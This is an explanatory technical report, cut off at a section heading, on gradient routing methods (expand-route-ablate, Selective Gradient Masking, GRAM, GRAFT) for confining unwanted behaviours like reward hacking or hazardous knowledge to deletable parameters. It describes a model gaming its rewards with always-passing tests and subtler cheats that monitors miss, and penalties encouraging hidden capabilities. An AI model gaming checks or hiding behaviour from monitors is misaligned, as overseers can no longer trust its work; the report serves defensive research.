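# Confining undesired behaviours to removable parameters during training

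## What it means to confine a behaviour to removable parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, have billions of them. Training sets their values by repeating the same steps over many examples. It gives the network an example, scores the output with a single number called the loss, and calculates, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Together these sensitivities make up the gradient. Training then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning also uses a gradient to update the parameters in small steps, but the network produces its own attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the updates make well-rewarded attempts more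 likely.

In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter, so what a model learns from unwanted examples mixes with everything else it has learned. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, also called gradient routing, that lets the developer choose which parameters each example may change. The developer confines updates from unwanted examples to a marked set of parameters, called the removable module, then deletes the module or sets it to zero before release, which is known as ablation. The parameters that remain in the deployed model are called the kept parameters. (Many papers call the removable parameters "forget" and the kept ones "retain".) It is an open question whether removing the module also removes the unwanted behaviour.

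A module in this sense is any part of a network that a developer can switch off as a unit. It may be a block set aside from the start of training, or an adapter, which is a small set of new parameters added to a finished network and trained while the original parameters stay frozen. A common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a language model consists of large matrices that multiply the signals passing through it. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction needs about 131,000. Because the correction is separate from W, a developer can remove it, or run many adapters on one shared base model.

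### A coding model that cheats its tests

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given integers to reach a target, using each exactly once. The model had to return code for a solution and for a test that checks it, and it earned full reward whenever the solution passed that test. It could therefore earn full reward without solving the problem by returning a test that always passes. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend.

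A developer can use a monitor to catch this. A monitor is a classifier, a rule or another model that flags examples of the unwanted behaviour. In this experiment, the monitor was a rule that flagged only the trivially passing tests, so it missed subtler cheats, such as removing the check that each integer appears only once.

The researchers also gave each layer of the model two groups of new neurons (small units that combine weighted inputs and pass on a result), one to keep and one to delete. Attempts that the monitor flagged could change only the removable neurons, while all other attempts changed both groups. By the end of training, the full model cheated often. Deleting the removable neurons almost stopped the cheating, and the model was still better at the honest version of the game than before training.

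Oddly, the developer allows the cheating and even rewards it. Why keep those attempts in training when the monitor has already flagged them?

### Filtering and penalties

The obvious alternative is to remove flagged examples from the training data, but how well this works depends on how accurate the labels are. Examples of the behaviour that weren't flagged stay in the data, and the model still learns from them. A stricter filter catches more of them but also removes more harmless data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the dangerous material with a precision of 44%, which means more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Applying it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

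Filtering also has trouble when wanted and unwanted behaviour need overlapping computation, which is called entanglement. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A narrow filter may leave enough general biology for a model to work out the rest, while a broad one makes the model useless to biologists. They suggest that routing could target a more limited set of capabilities for deletion, but concede that the trade-off would remain and that routing might only make it less severe.

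A penalty, which subtracts reward from flagged attempts, has a different weakness. Only cheats that the monitor catches lose reward, so training favours the kind it misses, and the penalised model in the arithmetic game learned that kind. Turner (2024), who supervised the original work, similarly warned in *Gradient Routing*, a short talk about it, that a penalty can give a model an incentive to keep a capability but hide it. Neither penalising flagged answers nor dropping them looks dependable with realistic monitors. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a small model could still learn to reward hack with either method.

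Under routing, the monitor's verdict determines which parameters an update changes, but does not affect the reward. A cheat that the monitor misses receives the same reward as one it detects, so the reward does not favour hidden cheating. This seems to be the best argument for the approach. However, cheating attempts that the monitor misses still change the kept parameters.

Absorption is supposed to close the gap. It is the hypothesis that a module already specialised in a behaviour also learns most of what unflagged examples teach about it. In the mechanism that Cloud and colleagues propose, flagged examples build features in the module that are useful for the behaviour in general. On an unflagged example, those features already reduce the error, so training pushes the kept parameters less towards developing the same features. Ward and colleagues call their own evidence for absorption weak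 and offer other explanations for why their method worked. One is that a model which already cheats in detectable ways gains little from trying undetectable ones, so it produces few examples of them.

If the labels were complete and correct, the case for routing over filtering would be weaker. When Cloud and colleagues compared methods on a small language model, filtering was the most resistant to later retraining when every unwanted example was labelled. Ward and colleagues report that routing often left the model worse at the wanted task than a penalty did, and they describe the choice as a trade-off between that loss and the risk of undetected cheating. A developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

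### Three conditions

"The confinement holds" is shorthand for three claims, and an experiment can support one of them while saying little about the others:

- the removable module carries the unwanted behaviour;
- the kept parameters do not carry it;
- the kept parameters still do the wanted task.

A module can fail to carry the behaviour because it gets too few examples. Cloud and colleagues trained a model on children's stories and treated stories about forests and trees as the unwanted material. One of the methods they compared gives each kind of data its own block of the network and runs only one block at a time. The forest block learned only from labelled forest stories, while the main block learned from all the other stories, including unlabelled forest stories. Whenever any labels were missing, deleting the forest block made the model *better* at predicting forest stories, because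 the main block had learned to predict them better than the forest block had.

Even when the removable module has thoroughly learned the unwanted behaviour, the kept parameters may learn it too, because a network can learn the same thing twice. Learning of the unwanted behaviour that ends up in the kept parameters is called leakage. Suppose the removable neurons in the arithmetic game had learned only to write tests that always pass. If an unflagged attempt then cheated by quietly altering the problem, those neurons would contribute little to the cheat, and the kept neurons could learn it. Ward and colleagues say their method can fail in this way if what the module learns from detected hacks does not generalise to undetected ones.

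Deleting the module can harm the wanted task, because the kept parameters were trained with the module present and came to depend on it. When Cloud and colleagues deleted a virology module from a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the loss at first rose more on ordinary educational web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). Brief training on ordinary text repaired most of the damage to the wanted task. The usual precaution is anchor training, which turns the module off during some training steps so that the kept parameters have to work without it. When Ward and colleagues left these steps out, performance on the wanted task fell to nearly zero in two of their six toy environments, but it did not change significantly in the arithmetic game.

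This last condition also affects how to read the evidence for the other two. A model broken by ablation also does not cheat, so a low rate of cheating after ablation is evidence of confinement only if the model can still do the task it was cheating on.

### Knowledge, capabilities and tendencies

So far "behaviour" has covered the contents of forest stories, skill at virology and a habit of cheating. These are different kinds of thing, and there is little reason to expect them to be equally easy to remove from a network.

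In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), knowledge is typically localised information, such as a specific fact. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Capabilities arise when many pieces of knowledge work together, so they are spread more diffusely across the parameters, and a model may be able to rebuild one from harmless parts. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reconstructs security exploits by combining basic programming concepts. A bad score straight after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the capability is gone. To find out whether it is gone or merely suppressed, Roland and colleagues run a relearning test, which trains the ablated model on a small sample of the removed material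 and measures how fast the behaviour returns.

A tendency, which some researchers call a propensity, differs from a capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it *tends* to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system can find the best assignment, but a bias about age or gender leads it to a worse one. In the paper's mathematical model, the chance of success rises steadily with capability, but it is highest when a tendency is within a certain band and falls on both sides, because a system can have too little or too much of a tendency.

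Reward hacking is mostly a tendency to misuse ordinary skills. Honest programmers often edit test files, for example, and developers want coding models to be able to do the same. So ablation can at best remove the inclination to use these skills for cheating, while leaving the skills intact.

Ward and colleagues trained a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, on records of coding work, half of which contained cheating. They then tested several versions with a prompt that explicitly told the model to cheat. The version without this training cheated on roughly 30% of the tasks, as did a version trained only on the honest half. Neither had learned to cheat from those records, but both already had the skills to do so when instructed. The version trained with routing never cheated under the same prompt, though this result rests on one training run and 99 test tasks. Routing can therefore reduce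 a tendency further than is useful, and the researchers remark that this result may not be desirable, since the model is disobeying its user.

So a tendency's rate is often better compared with its rate before training, or with the rate in a model that never trained on the bad examples, than with zero. A tendency that has disappeared on ordinary prompts could also return under a different prompt, or after a little more training, through skills that the model had to keep.

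### The link to continual learning

Research on continual learning has long dealt with a closely related problem, which is how to learn step by step from data whose make-up changes over time without losing what was learned before. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains why neural networks are bad at this. Training on a new task moves the parameters towards values that suit it, and usually away from values that suited the old one. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small changes might mostly cancel out, but by 1990 experiments on simple networks had shown that even a little training on new data could wipe out much of what a network had learned from the old data. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The broader term, interference, covers any change in performance on one task that comes from training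 on another through shared parameters.

One family of remedies is parameter isolation, which *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes as assigning different model capacity to different tasks. O-LoRA, one of the methods reviewed in *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), isolates tasks partially. It trains successive tasks in low-rank subspaces that are approximately orthogonal, so an update for one task should have little effect on another. At the extreme, every task has its own network, which eliminates interference but, as van de Ven and colleagues note, also prevents anything learned on one task from helping with another. The same trade-off appears in *CRAFT* (2026), a method that adapts a model by intervening on its internal representations. Separate interventions prevent transfer,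 while a single shared one makes unrelated tasks compete.

Continual learning is closely related to gradient routing. Researchers in both fields study whether training on one thing changes weights that serve another, and they try to prevent this by using different data to update different weights. Continual learning is meant to stop the shared parameters from losing something wanted, while gradient routing is meant mainly to stop them from learning something unwanted.

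Continual learning differs from routing mainly in the order of the data. In continual learning, tasks arrive in sequence, or at least in a mixture that shifts over time, whereas routing usually mixes flagged and unflagged examples throughout training. This order affects forgetting. van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network which forgets its first task while training on a second can learn both if their examples alternate. With mixed data, then, the kept parameters can learn both the wanted task and the unwanted behaviour, and training on the wanted task need not remove the unwanted behaviour. Order matters again only if the developer continues training the model after ablation.

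The two fields also make different assumptions about labels. Methods that give each task its own weights generally assume that each example's task is known, which makes forgetting easy to prevent. Routing has to handle examples that the monitor has missed. The success of parameter isolation is therefore good evidence that blocking updates to weights prevents forgetting, but much weaker evidence about which weights an unflagged example will affect.

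## How the training methods work

Each training step has a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass runs an example through the network and computes the loss. The backward pass works back through the layers to calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the intermediate values and the parameters. The original form of gradient routing changes only the backward pass. Later methods block gradients at other points and also switch off parts of the network during some forward passes.

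### Weighting the backward pass

Cloud and colleagues describe a network as a graph. Each node is one calculation, such as the output of a neuron, and edges link it to the later calculations that use its result. The standard backward pass finds the gradient at a node v by adding up what returns along its edges:

gradient(v) = Σ gradient(u) × ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over every node u that uses the output of v, and ∂u/∂v is how much u changes when v changes slightly. Gradient routing adds a weight α to each term:

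gradient(v) = Σ α × gradient(u) × ∂u/∂v

The developer can set the weight α separately for every edge and every training example. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 stops the example from changing any earlier parameters through that edge. A weight between 0 and 1 shrinks the gradient, and a negative weight reverses it, which pushes the parameters behind that edge towards a higher loss on the example.

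The weights do not change the forward pass, so the model makes the same prediction as it would without them, and a flagged example still runs through the whole network, including the kept parameters. Absorption depends on running the whole network, because the removable module can reduce the error on an unflagged example only if it takes part in the prediction. In a design that runs a separate block for each kind of data, the removable module would not run on unflagged examples.

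Nobody sets billions of weights by hand. Cloud and colleagues sort the training data into a few groups, such as forest stories and all other stories, and apply weights only to the outputs of a few layers. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, one line is enough:

```python
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` holds the outputs of a layer, `mask` holds the weights, and `detach()` returns the same numbers but blocks the gradient. Suppose a neuron outputs 3. With a mask of 1, the line gives 3 + 0, and the full gradient flows back. With a mask of 0, it gives 0 + 3, and no gradient flows back. With a mask of −0.75, it gives −2.25 + 5.25, which is still 3, but the gradient flows back with its sign reversed and its size reduced by a quarter.

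### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues turned this rule into three steps for removing a topic from a language model. The model was a transformer, the standard design for language models. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. In the MLP, one matrix feeds a row of hidden neurons, and a second matrix, the down-projection, turns their outputs into the result the layer passes on.

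The first step, *expand*, adds neurons with random starting weights. In the model trained on children's stories, the researchers added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five of its eight layers.

The second step, *route*, trains the whole model from scratch on all the stories. In labelled forest stories, the mask reduces or reverses the gradient through the original neurons of those five layers, while the new neurons learn normally. It multiplies the gradient by a weight that depends on the token (a word or piece of a word) the model is trying to predict. The weight is −0.75 for "tree", which occurs only in forest stories, and 1 for "the", which is common everywhere, so the gradient for "the" doesn't change. "Bird" is about four times as frequent in forest stories as in the others, and its weight lies in between. Because the weight for "tree" is negative, the original neurons get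 slightly worse at predicting it while the new ones learn to predict it. Cloud and colleagues speculate that routing on particular tokens sets up an "internal tug of war" between the two groups of neurons.

The last step, *ablate*, deletes the added neurons. The researchers then trained the remaining model on 64 ordinary stories, usually for no more than two training steps, to repair the damage caused by the deletion.

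Expanding the network is optional. For the larger virology model, Cloud and colleagues reserved 80 existing neurons in each of the first eight layers. They labelled the data using only a list of 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "PCR". Training routed the gradient only at these tokens, regardless of the surrounding text, so a sentence about viruses that contained none of them updated the whole network.

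In a small reinforcement learning version, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid and should finish on a diamond rather than a ghost. The agent has one expert network for diamonds, another for ghosts, and a third network that decides how to mix the two experts' outputs. The type of square the agent finishes on is known for only some attempts. After those attempts, only the matching expert of the two learns from the result, and the mixing network learns to select that expert. After all other attempts, all three networks learn. After training, the developer runs the diamond expert alone.

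### Selective Gradient Masking

A mask on a neuron's output closes off less than it seems to. Write the hidden outputs of an MLP as h = f(W₁x) and its result as y = W₂h, where x is the input, f is a fixed nonlinear function and W₂ is the down-projection. The weight in W₂ that connects hidden neuron j to output k has this gradient:

gradient(yₖ) × hⱼ

The backward pass has both of these numbers before it reaches neuron j, so setting the gradient at hⱼ to zero protects the weights leading into the neuron but not the weights leading out of it. A flagged example therefore cannot train a kept neuron to detect something new, but it can still change what the network does when that neuron is active.

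Shilov and colleagues closed this gap in December 2025 with Selective Gradient Masking. The method runs the backward pass normally, then sets the gradients of the kept *parameters* to zero before the update. This protects the down-projections and the matrices that do the same job for the attention heads.

Selective Gradient Masking gives the removable parameters their full gradient, which masking gradients at neurons' outputs can fail to do. A removable neuron in an early layer affects the loss partly through kept neurons in later layers. If a mask blocks the gradient at those later neurons, the early neuron's update no longer follows the true gradient of the loss.

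In the paper's largest model, which has 254 million parameters, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer. Training divides the data into three groups:

- Examples labelled as unwanted go through the whole network but update only the removable parameters.
- Examples labelled as harmless go through the network with the removable parameters set to zero, so they update only the kept parameters.
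- Unlabelled examples go through the whole network and update everything, as in ordinary training.

The last group, the unlabelled documents, allows for labelling errors. A document that can't be classified confidently can be left unlabelled, and absorption is then supposed to limit what the kept parameters learn from it. In practice this group was also by far the largest, so most of the training was ordinary training. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues put every article classified as biology in the unwanted group, a random tenth of the remaining articles in the harmless group, and the rest in the unlabelled group.

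Training on labelled unwanted data does not update most of the kept parameters. It still updates the few that normalise the signals between layers. In an experiment that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, it also updated the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers), because many Spanish tokens never occur in English text.

A developer can also let unwanted data update more of the network. Shilov and colleagues describe variants in which this data updates the down-projections, or everything except the first MLP matrix. The second closely resembles memorisation sinks, a method for confining memorised text. Letting the data update more parameters may suit a developer who wants two models from one training run, a full one for trusted users and a restricted one for everybody else, because the full model then has more parameters in which to learn the restricted subject.

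### One core with several modules

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues extended the idea of serving different users from one training run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), trains one model from which the developer can remove any combination of modules. A virologist might need help with virology but not with cyberattacks, and a security team might need the reverse. Training a separate model on filtered data for every combination would be very expensive.

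GRAM keeps a normal transformer as the core. In every layer it adds a small extra MLP for each restricted domain, next to the core's own MLP. In the version with 800 million parameters, the core MLP had 6,400 hidden neurons per layer. The modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp had 640 each. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. The MLPs' outputs are simply added:

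output = core(x) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(x)

Each mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The data's label determines these values during training, and the developer chooses them afterwards. Four modules give 16 possible combinations.

Each training batch is a small set of examples from one dataset. A batch from a restricted domain, such as virology, runs through the core and the virology module, with the other modules off. The virology module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only with a certain probability, which Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread. With a spread of 0, only the module learns from virology batches, and with a spread of 1, the core also learns from all of them.

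A higher auxiliary spread should make the full model better at virology, because the core can develop features that the small module builds on. But the core stays in every version of the model, so whatever it learns remains after ablation. In the main experiments on real text, the auxiliary spread was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches even though all of them were correctly labelled. Selective Gradient Masking is designed to prevent this kind of learning, whereas GRAM permits a chosen amount of it.

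A second probability, core robustness, applies to batches of general text. Training always updates the core on these batches and, with this probability, also switches on one random module and updates it too. If core robustness is 0, the core never processes general text with a module active during training, so switching on a module later may disturb ordinary abilities. If it is 1, the core never processes general text alone and may come to rely on having some module active. A high value also means that more of each module's training uses material outside its domain. Roland and colleagues recommend moderate values for both probabilities, roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for auxiliary spread and 0.2 to 0.5 for core robustness.

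The restricted domains together made up only 1% of the data, so training sampled most of them three times as often as their size would suggest, and Lisp four times as often. It used less general text to keep the total computation the same. When a batch has no label, GRAM switches on every module and updates everything.

Even when a parameter's gradient is zero, the parameter can keep changing for a while. This is because most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) that keeps a running average of gradients from earlier examples. GRAM, like Selective Gradient Masking, therefore gives each set of parameters its own optimiser, so that training can skip a module's update altogether.

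Adding up the gradients of several small batches before making one update saves memory, but it causes another problem when those batches should update different modules. A shared total mixes their gradients, which cannot be separated afterwards. Roland and colleagues therefore include in each module's total only the gradients from batches meant for that module.

### Routing during reinforcement learning

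All of these language model methods act during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Reward hacking usually appears later, during reinforcement learning. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues adapted routing to reinforcement learning with GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), the method used in the arithmetic game.

GRAFT freezes the finished model and adds two adapters of equal size to every layer, one to keep and one to remove. The output of a layer's MLP becomes:

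output = MLP(x) + kept(x) + removable(x)

Each adapter is a small MLP, with 64 hidden neurons per layer in the eight-billion-parameter model. Its down-projection starts at zero, so neither adapter has any effect at first, and only the routing makes them develop differently.

Ward and colleagues tried LoRA adapters and decided against them. Two LoRA corrections to the same matrix W are added to give W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and the loss depends only on this sum. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could take any values, every unflagged attempt would give them identical gradients, and they would learn the same things from it. The low-rank form weakens this effect, but the researchers expect some of it to remain. Two small MLPs avoid the problem because they have separate hidden neurons.

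At the start of each training step, the model makes several attempts at every prompt (16 in the arithmetic game) with both adapters switched on. Each attempt receives its normal reward, and the monitor flags suspected cheats.

Next, the algorithm calculates how strongly to encourage or discourage each attempt. GRAFT builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares a group of attempts at the same prompt. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

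GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of that average. Suppose a group has two flagged cheats, each with a reward of 1, and two unflagged attempts, with rewards of 1 and 0. The ordinary average is 0.75, so the unflagged attempts would have advantages of +0.25 and −0.75 before the division. The kept adapter learns only from those two, so on balance it would learn to avoid what it had been doing. With flagged attempts left out, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel out.

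The flags therefore affect the size of the updates, although they never change a reward. In the example, the advantage of each flagged cheat rises from +0.25 to +0.5. Ward and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because changing the average in GRPO does not change what the model learns in expectation. They note that this is only approximately true here. For instance, if only one attempt in a group is unflagged, its advantage is always zero.

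Unflagged attempts update both adapters, while flagged attempts update only the removable one, at double strength. The doubling is needed because blocking one of two equally sized adapters roughly halves the total push towards a flagged cheat. Without it, the model would learn detected cheats more slowly than undetected ones, and the monitor would in effect become part of the reward.

Adam would undo this doubling because it sets each parameter's step by dividing a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If a parameter in the removable adapter has a gradient that always has size 1 and comes entirely from flagged attempts, doubling raises the gradient to 2, but the size estimate also rises to 2, so the step stays the same. Similarly, if routing removes half of a parameter's gradient in the kept adapter, the size estimate also halves, and the step returns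 to full strength. GRAFT corrects for both effects by estimating the size from the gradient as it would have been without routing. The steps in these two examples then become twice and half their normal size, as intended.

Deleting the removable adapter after training may also remove useful skills, since honest attempts updated it too.

The same scheme works for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples. This version has no attempts or advantages, and the labels alone determine which adapter each example updates. A related method, inoculation adapters, first trains the removable adapter on the labelled examples and then freezes it, whereas GRAFT trains both adapters together.

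### Training the deployed configuration

The GRAFT steps described so far all run with the removable adapter on, so the method adds anchor training to prepare the kept adapter to work alone. In the arithmetic game, each step included 1,024 attempts at the game with both adapters on and 64 attempts at other programming problems, from the practice site LeetCode, with only the kept adapter on. The model had no opportunity to cheat on the LeetCode problems.

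The pretraining methods also prepare the model to work without its removable parameters, but in other ways. Selective Gradient Masking sets those parameters to zero when it trains on the harmless group. GRAM trains on some of its general text with every module off, which happens in four batches out of five when core robustness is 0.2. The original three-step recipe does neither during training and relies on the short repair afterwards.

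Anchor data needs to be cleaner than the rest because, with the removable module off, the kept parameters receive the whole update from any unwanted example. In reinforcement learning the mistake can also grow, because rewarding a cheat makes the model cheat more in later steps. Ward and colleagues concede that a task without opportunities to cheat may be hard to find. For their smaller experiments they reused the training task, switched off the removable adapter and penalised flagged attempts. This exposes the kept adapter to some of the pressure towards hidden cheating that routing is meant to avoid, but on only a fifth of the attempts. In supervised fine-tuning they used a random 1% of the unlabelled records, some of which contained cheating. They consider a little cheating acceptable there because the records are fixed, so the model's behaviour cannot add more.

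The table compares the main version of each method. "Shared parameters" are those that can change in response to labelled unwanted data during training and that stay in the deployed model.

| Method | Training stage | What is labelled | Shared parameters | What is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing (expand, route, ablate) | Pretraining | Stories, with weights for each token | Attention, embeddings, layers without added neurons, and down-projections | The added neurons |
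| Selective Gradient Masking | Pretraining | Documents, as unwanted or harmless | Normalisation parameters, and embeddings in one experiment | Reserved attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer |
| GRAM | Pretraining | Datasets, by domain | The whole core, at a rate set by the auxiliary spread | The modules for any chosen domains |
| GRAFT | Reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning | Whole attempts or records | None, as the original model is frozen | The removable adapter |

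## What gradient masks guarantee in theory and where leakage can enter

A gradient mask guarantees only that a flagged example makes no direct update to the masked parameters. Write k for the kept parameters, m for the removable module, ℓ for the loss on one example and η for the size of a training step. In plain gradient descent, with the mask on the parameters themselves, a flagged example gives

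Δk = 0 and Δm = −η × ∂ℓ(k, m)/∂m

while an unflagged example changes the kept parameters as well:

Δk = −η × ∂ℓ(k, m)/∂k

This last gradient depends on m, which flagged examples have shaped. Flagged examples therefore influence the kept parameters indirectly, through every later example that runs with the module on. A developer could prevent this by switching the module off for all unflagged examples, but that would rule out absorption.

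In GRAFT, flagged attempts can affect the kept adapter in another indirect way. GRAFT divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, and Ward and colleagues include flagged attempts in that spread. A flagged cheat therefore changes the size of the updates that unflagged attempts in its group make to the kept adapter.

So the guarantee covers single updates and leaves open what the kept parameters contain at the end. Leakage can enter by six routes:

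- unflagged examples that show the unwanted behaviour;
- the optimiser, which rescales updates and carries them over to later steps;
- shared weights that the mask leaves open, such as embeddings and projections;
- kept parameters that adapt to an active module;
- wanted data that teaches the same skills;
- text that the full model writes and the kept parameters then learn from.

### Unflagged examples in a toy model

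The following toy model is this report's own. A behaviour has strength r + f, where r comes from the kept parameters and f from the removable module. Every training example shows the behaviour at strength 1, the loss is ½(1 − r − f)², and both r and f start at 0. A monitor flags a random share p of the examples. Flagged examples update only f, while the rest update both r and f.

Here r and f are the contributions of the retained and removable parameters to the undesired behaviour, and p is the fraction of examples of it that are flagged. Each example increases the contributions it can update at the same rate, e = 1 − r − f. All examples update f, but only the unflagged ones update r, so f grows at rate e and r at rate (1 − p)e. Their ratio stays fixed until r + f reaches 1 and learning stops, which leaves r = (1 − p)/(2 − p). Ablation sets f to zero, so r is what remains of the behaviour.

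| Training rule | r after training | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out flagged examples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Route flagged examples | (1 − p)/(2 − p) | 1/3 | 1/11 |
| Route them and double their updates | (1 − p)/2 | 1/4 | 1/20 |
| Route them, with both parameters' updates rescaled to equal size | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Learn f fully from flagged examples first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In theory, filtering does badly because the unflagged examples keep updating r until it has learned the whole behaviour. A better monitor only slows this down. The theory underestimates how well filtering works in practice, since real training stops at some point and a few missed examples may not be enough to teach a difficult skill.

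In the last row, f has already removed the error by the time the first unflagged example arrives, so r has nothing left to learn. Ward and colleagues call this inoculation. The module already makes the missed cheats likely, so those cheats produce smaller updates. Ward and colleagues distinguish this from absorption in a narrower sense, where a smaller *share* of each update goes to the kept parameters. The toy model has no such absorption because every unflagged example pushes r and f equally hard.

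It also assumes that the model learns exactly the same thing from missed examples as from flagged ones. Suppose the developer trains f fully and then freezes it, but only 60% of what f learned carries over to a kind of cheat that the monitor never flags. An error of 0.4 remains on those cheats, and r learns to correct all of it.

In one of Ward and colleagues' small environments, the model added numbers and could cheat by inserting words such as "indeed". The share of cheats that the monitor could detect mattered. At the start, about four fifths were detectable. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable kinds, the model trained with routing cheated about 60% of the time.

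### The optimiser

The fourth row of the table shows the result with Adam. In a large mixed batch, the average gradient is (1 − p)e for r and e for f. Adam rescales these gradients to the same size, so the two parameters take equal steps and each ends at one half, with or without doubling.

The effect is weaker in small batches. If every batch is a single example, r receives either a full gradient or none. The zeros reduce its average gradient to 1 − p of its full value, but they reduce Adam's size estimate, which is a root mean square, only to √(1 − p) of its full value. With p = 0.9, r ends at about 0.24, still well above 1/11.

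*Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the same difficulty in networks that learn one image task after another. The method masks gradients to protect what the network learned from earlier tasks, but Adam can turn masked gradients into steps that are far too large or too small. The paper fixes this by rescaling each step so that masking shrinks it by the same proportion as the gradient. GRAFT's correction, which estimates the size from the unrouted gradient, has a similar purpose. In the toy model, GRAFT's correction brings r back to (1 − p)/2.

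Adam also uses momentum, a running average of past gradients that keeps parameters moving after their gradient has fallen to zero. At the usual setting of 0.9, only a tenth of a gradient's effect arrives in its own step, and the rest is spread over later steps. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) points out that this mixes the previous task's gradients with the current one's. In *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (2024), forgetting of the first task on a standard image test always increased with momentum when the running average carried over between tasks.

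In routing, whether flagged gradients leak through momentum depends on when the mask is applied. If the mask acts before the optimiser sees the gradient, any movement that momentum still causes in the kept parameters comes only from unflagged examples. If the flagged gradient enters the running average and the mask blocks only that step's update, the gradient will still move the kept parameters on the next unflagged example. GRAFT includes flagged gradients in the kept adapter's size estimate but not in its momentum. Because the size estimate uses squared gradients, which don't preserve direction, flagged cheats can change how far the kept adapter moves but not which way.

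### Two adapters on one matrix

The toy model is also the simplest case of the problem that led Ward and colleagues to avoid LoRA, which is that two full-matrix adapters on the same W learn the same things from unflagged examples. If the layer computes y = (W + Δ₁ + Δ₂)x and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, then

∂L/∂Δ₁ = ∂L/∂Δ₂ = gxᵀ

Unflagged examples update both adapters equally, even if only one already specialises in cheating, so only flagged examples can make the adapters differ. Removing the module also removes half of what honest examples teach.

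In a real LoRA adapter, Δ = BA and the gradient for B is g(Ax)ᵀ. This gradient depends on the adapter's own A, so two adapters no longer receive identical updates, though the pair comes closer to the full-matrix case as the rank rises. In experiments by Ward and colleagues, LoRA adapters confined behaviour less well than small MLPs.

The identity does not apply to separate hidden neurons because the gradient for a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to that neuron's output. If a removable neuron responds strongly to cheating and a kept one hardly responds, training on an unflagged cheat mostly changes the removable neuron's weights.

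An early lead can then grow, which is absorption in the narrow sense. A neuron's contribution is roughly the product of its input and output weights, and each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so a neuron that contributes more learns faster. We can imitate this in the toy model by setting r = a² and f = b² and training a and b. If r and f both start at 0.01, plain gradient descent brings r to about 0.10 for p = 0.5 and 0.016 for p = 0.9, compared with 1/3 and 1/11 before.

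None of this guarantees separation, because a kept neuron that happens to respond to cheating can learn from it as easily as a removable one. Low-rank adapters should also get some of the same benefit, since LoRA's two factors form a product too. In exploratory runs, Ward and colleagues saw no strong difference in gradient size between their two MLP adapters.

### Weights that the mask leaves open

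If a mask leaves some shared weights open, flagged examples train them directly, and ablation does not touch them. The embeddings show how far this can reach. To predict the next token, a language model compares its final internal signal h with a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The gradient for the row of token v is

(predicted probability of v − 1) × h

if v is the correct next token, and the same without the −1 if it is not. Every prediction therefore changes every row at least slightly, including rows for tokens that never appear in the unwanted text.

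Shilov and colleagues used one table both to read tokens and to predict them. In their bilingual experiment, updates to this table from Spanish text also changed the rows for English words, and all of those changes stayed in the deployed model.

Leaving projections open has a measurable drawback. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the variants that left the down-projections open to biology text, with or without all the attention heads, predicted other topics better than the fully masked version. But at any given level of performance on those topics, they also predicted biology better than both the fully masked model and models trained on filtered data.

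GRAFT closes this route by freezing the original model, but freezing does not remove what that model already knows.

### Kept parameters that adapt to the module

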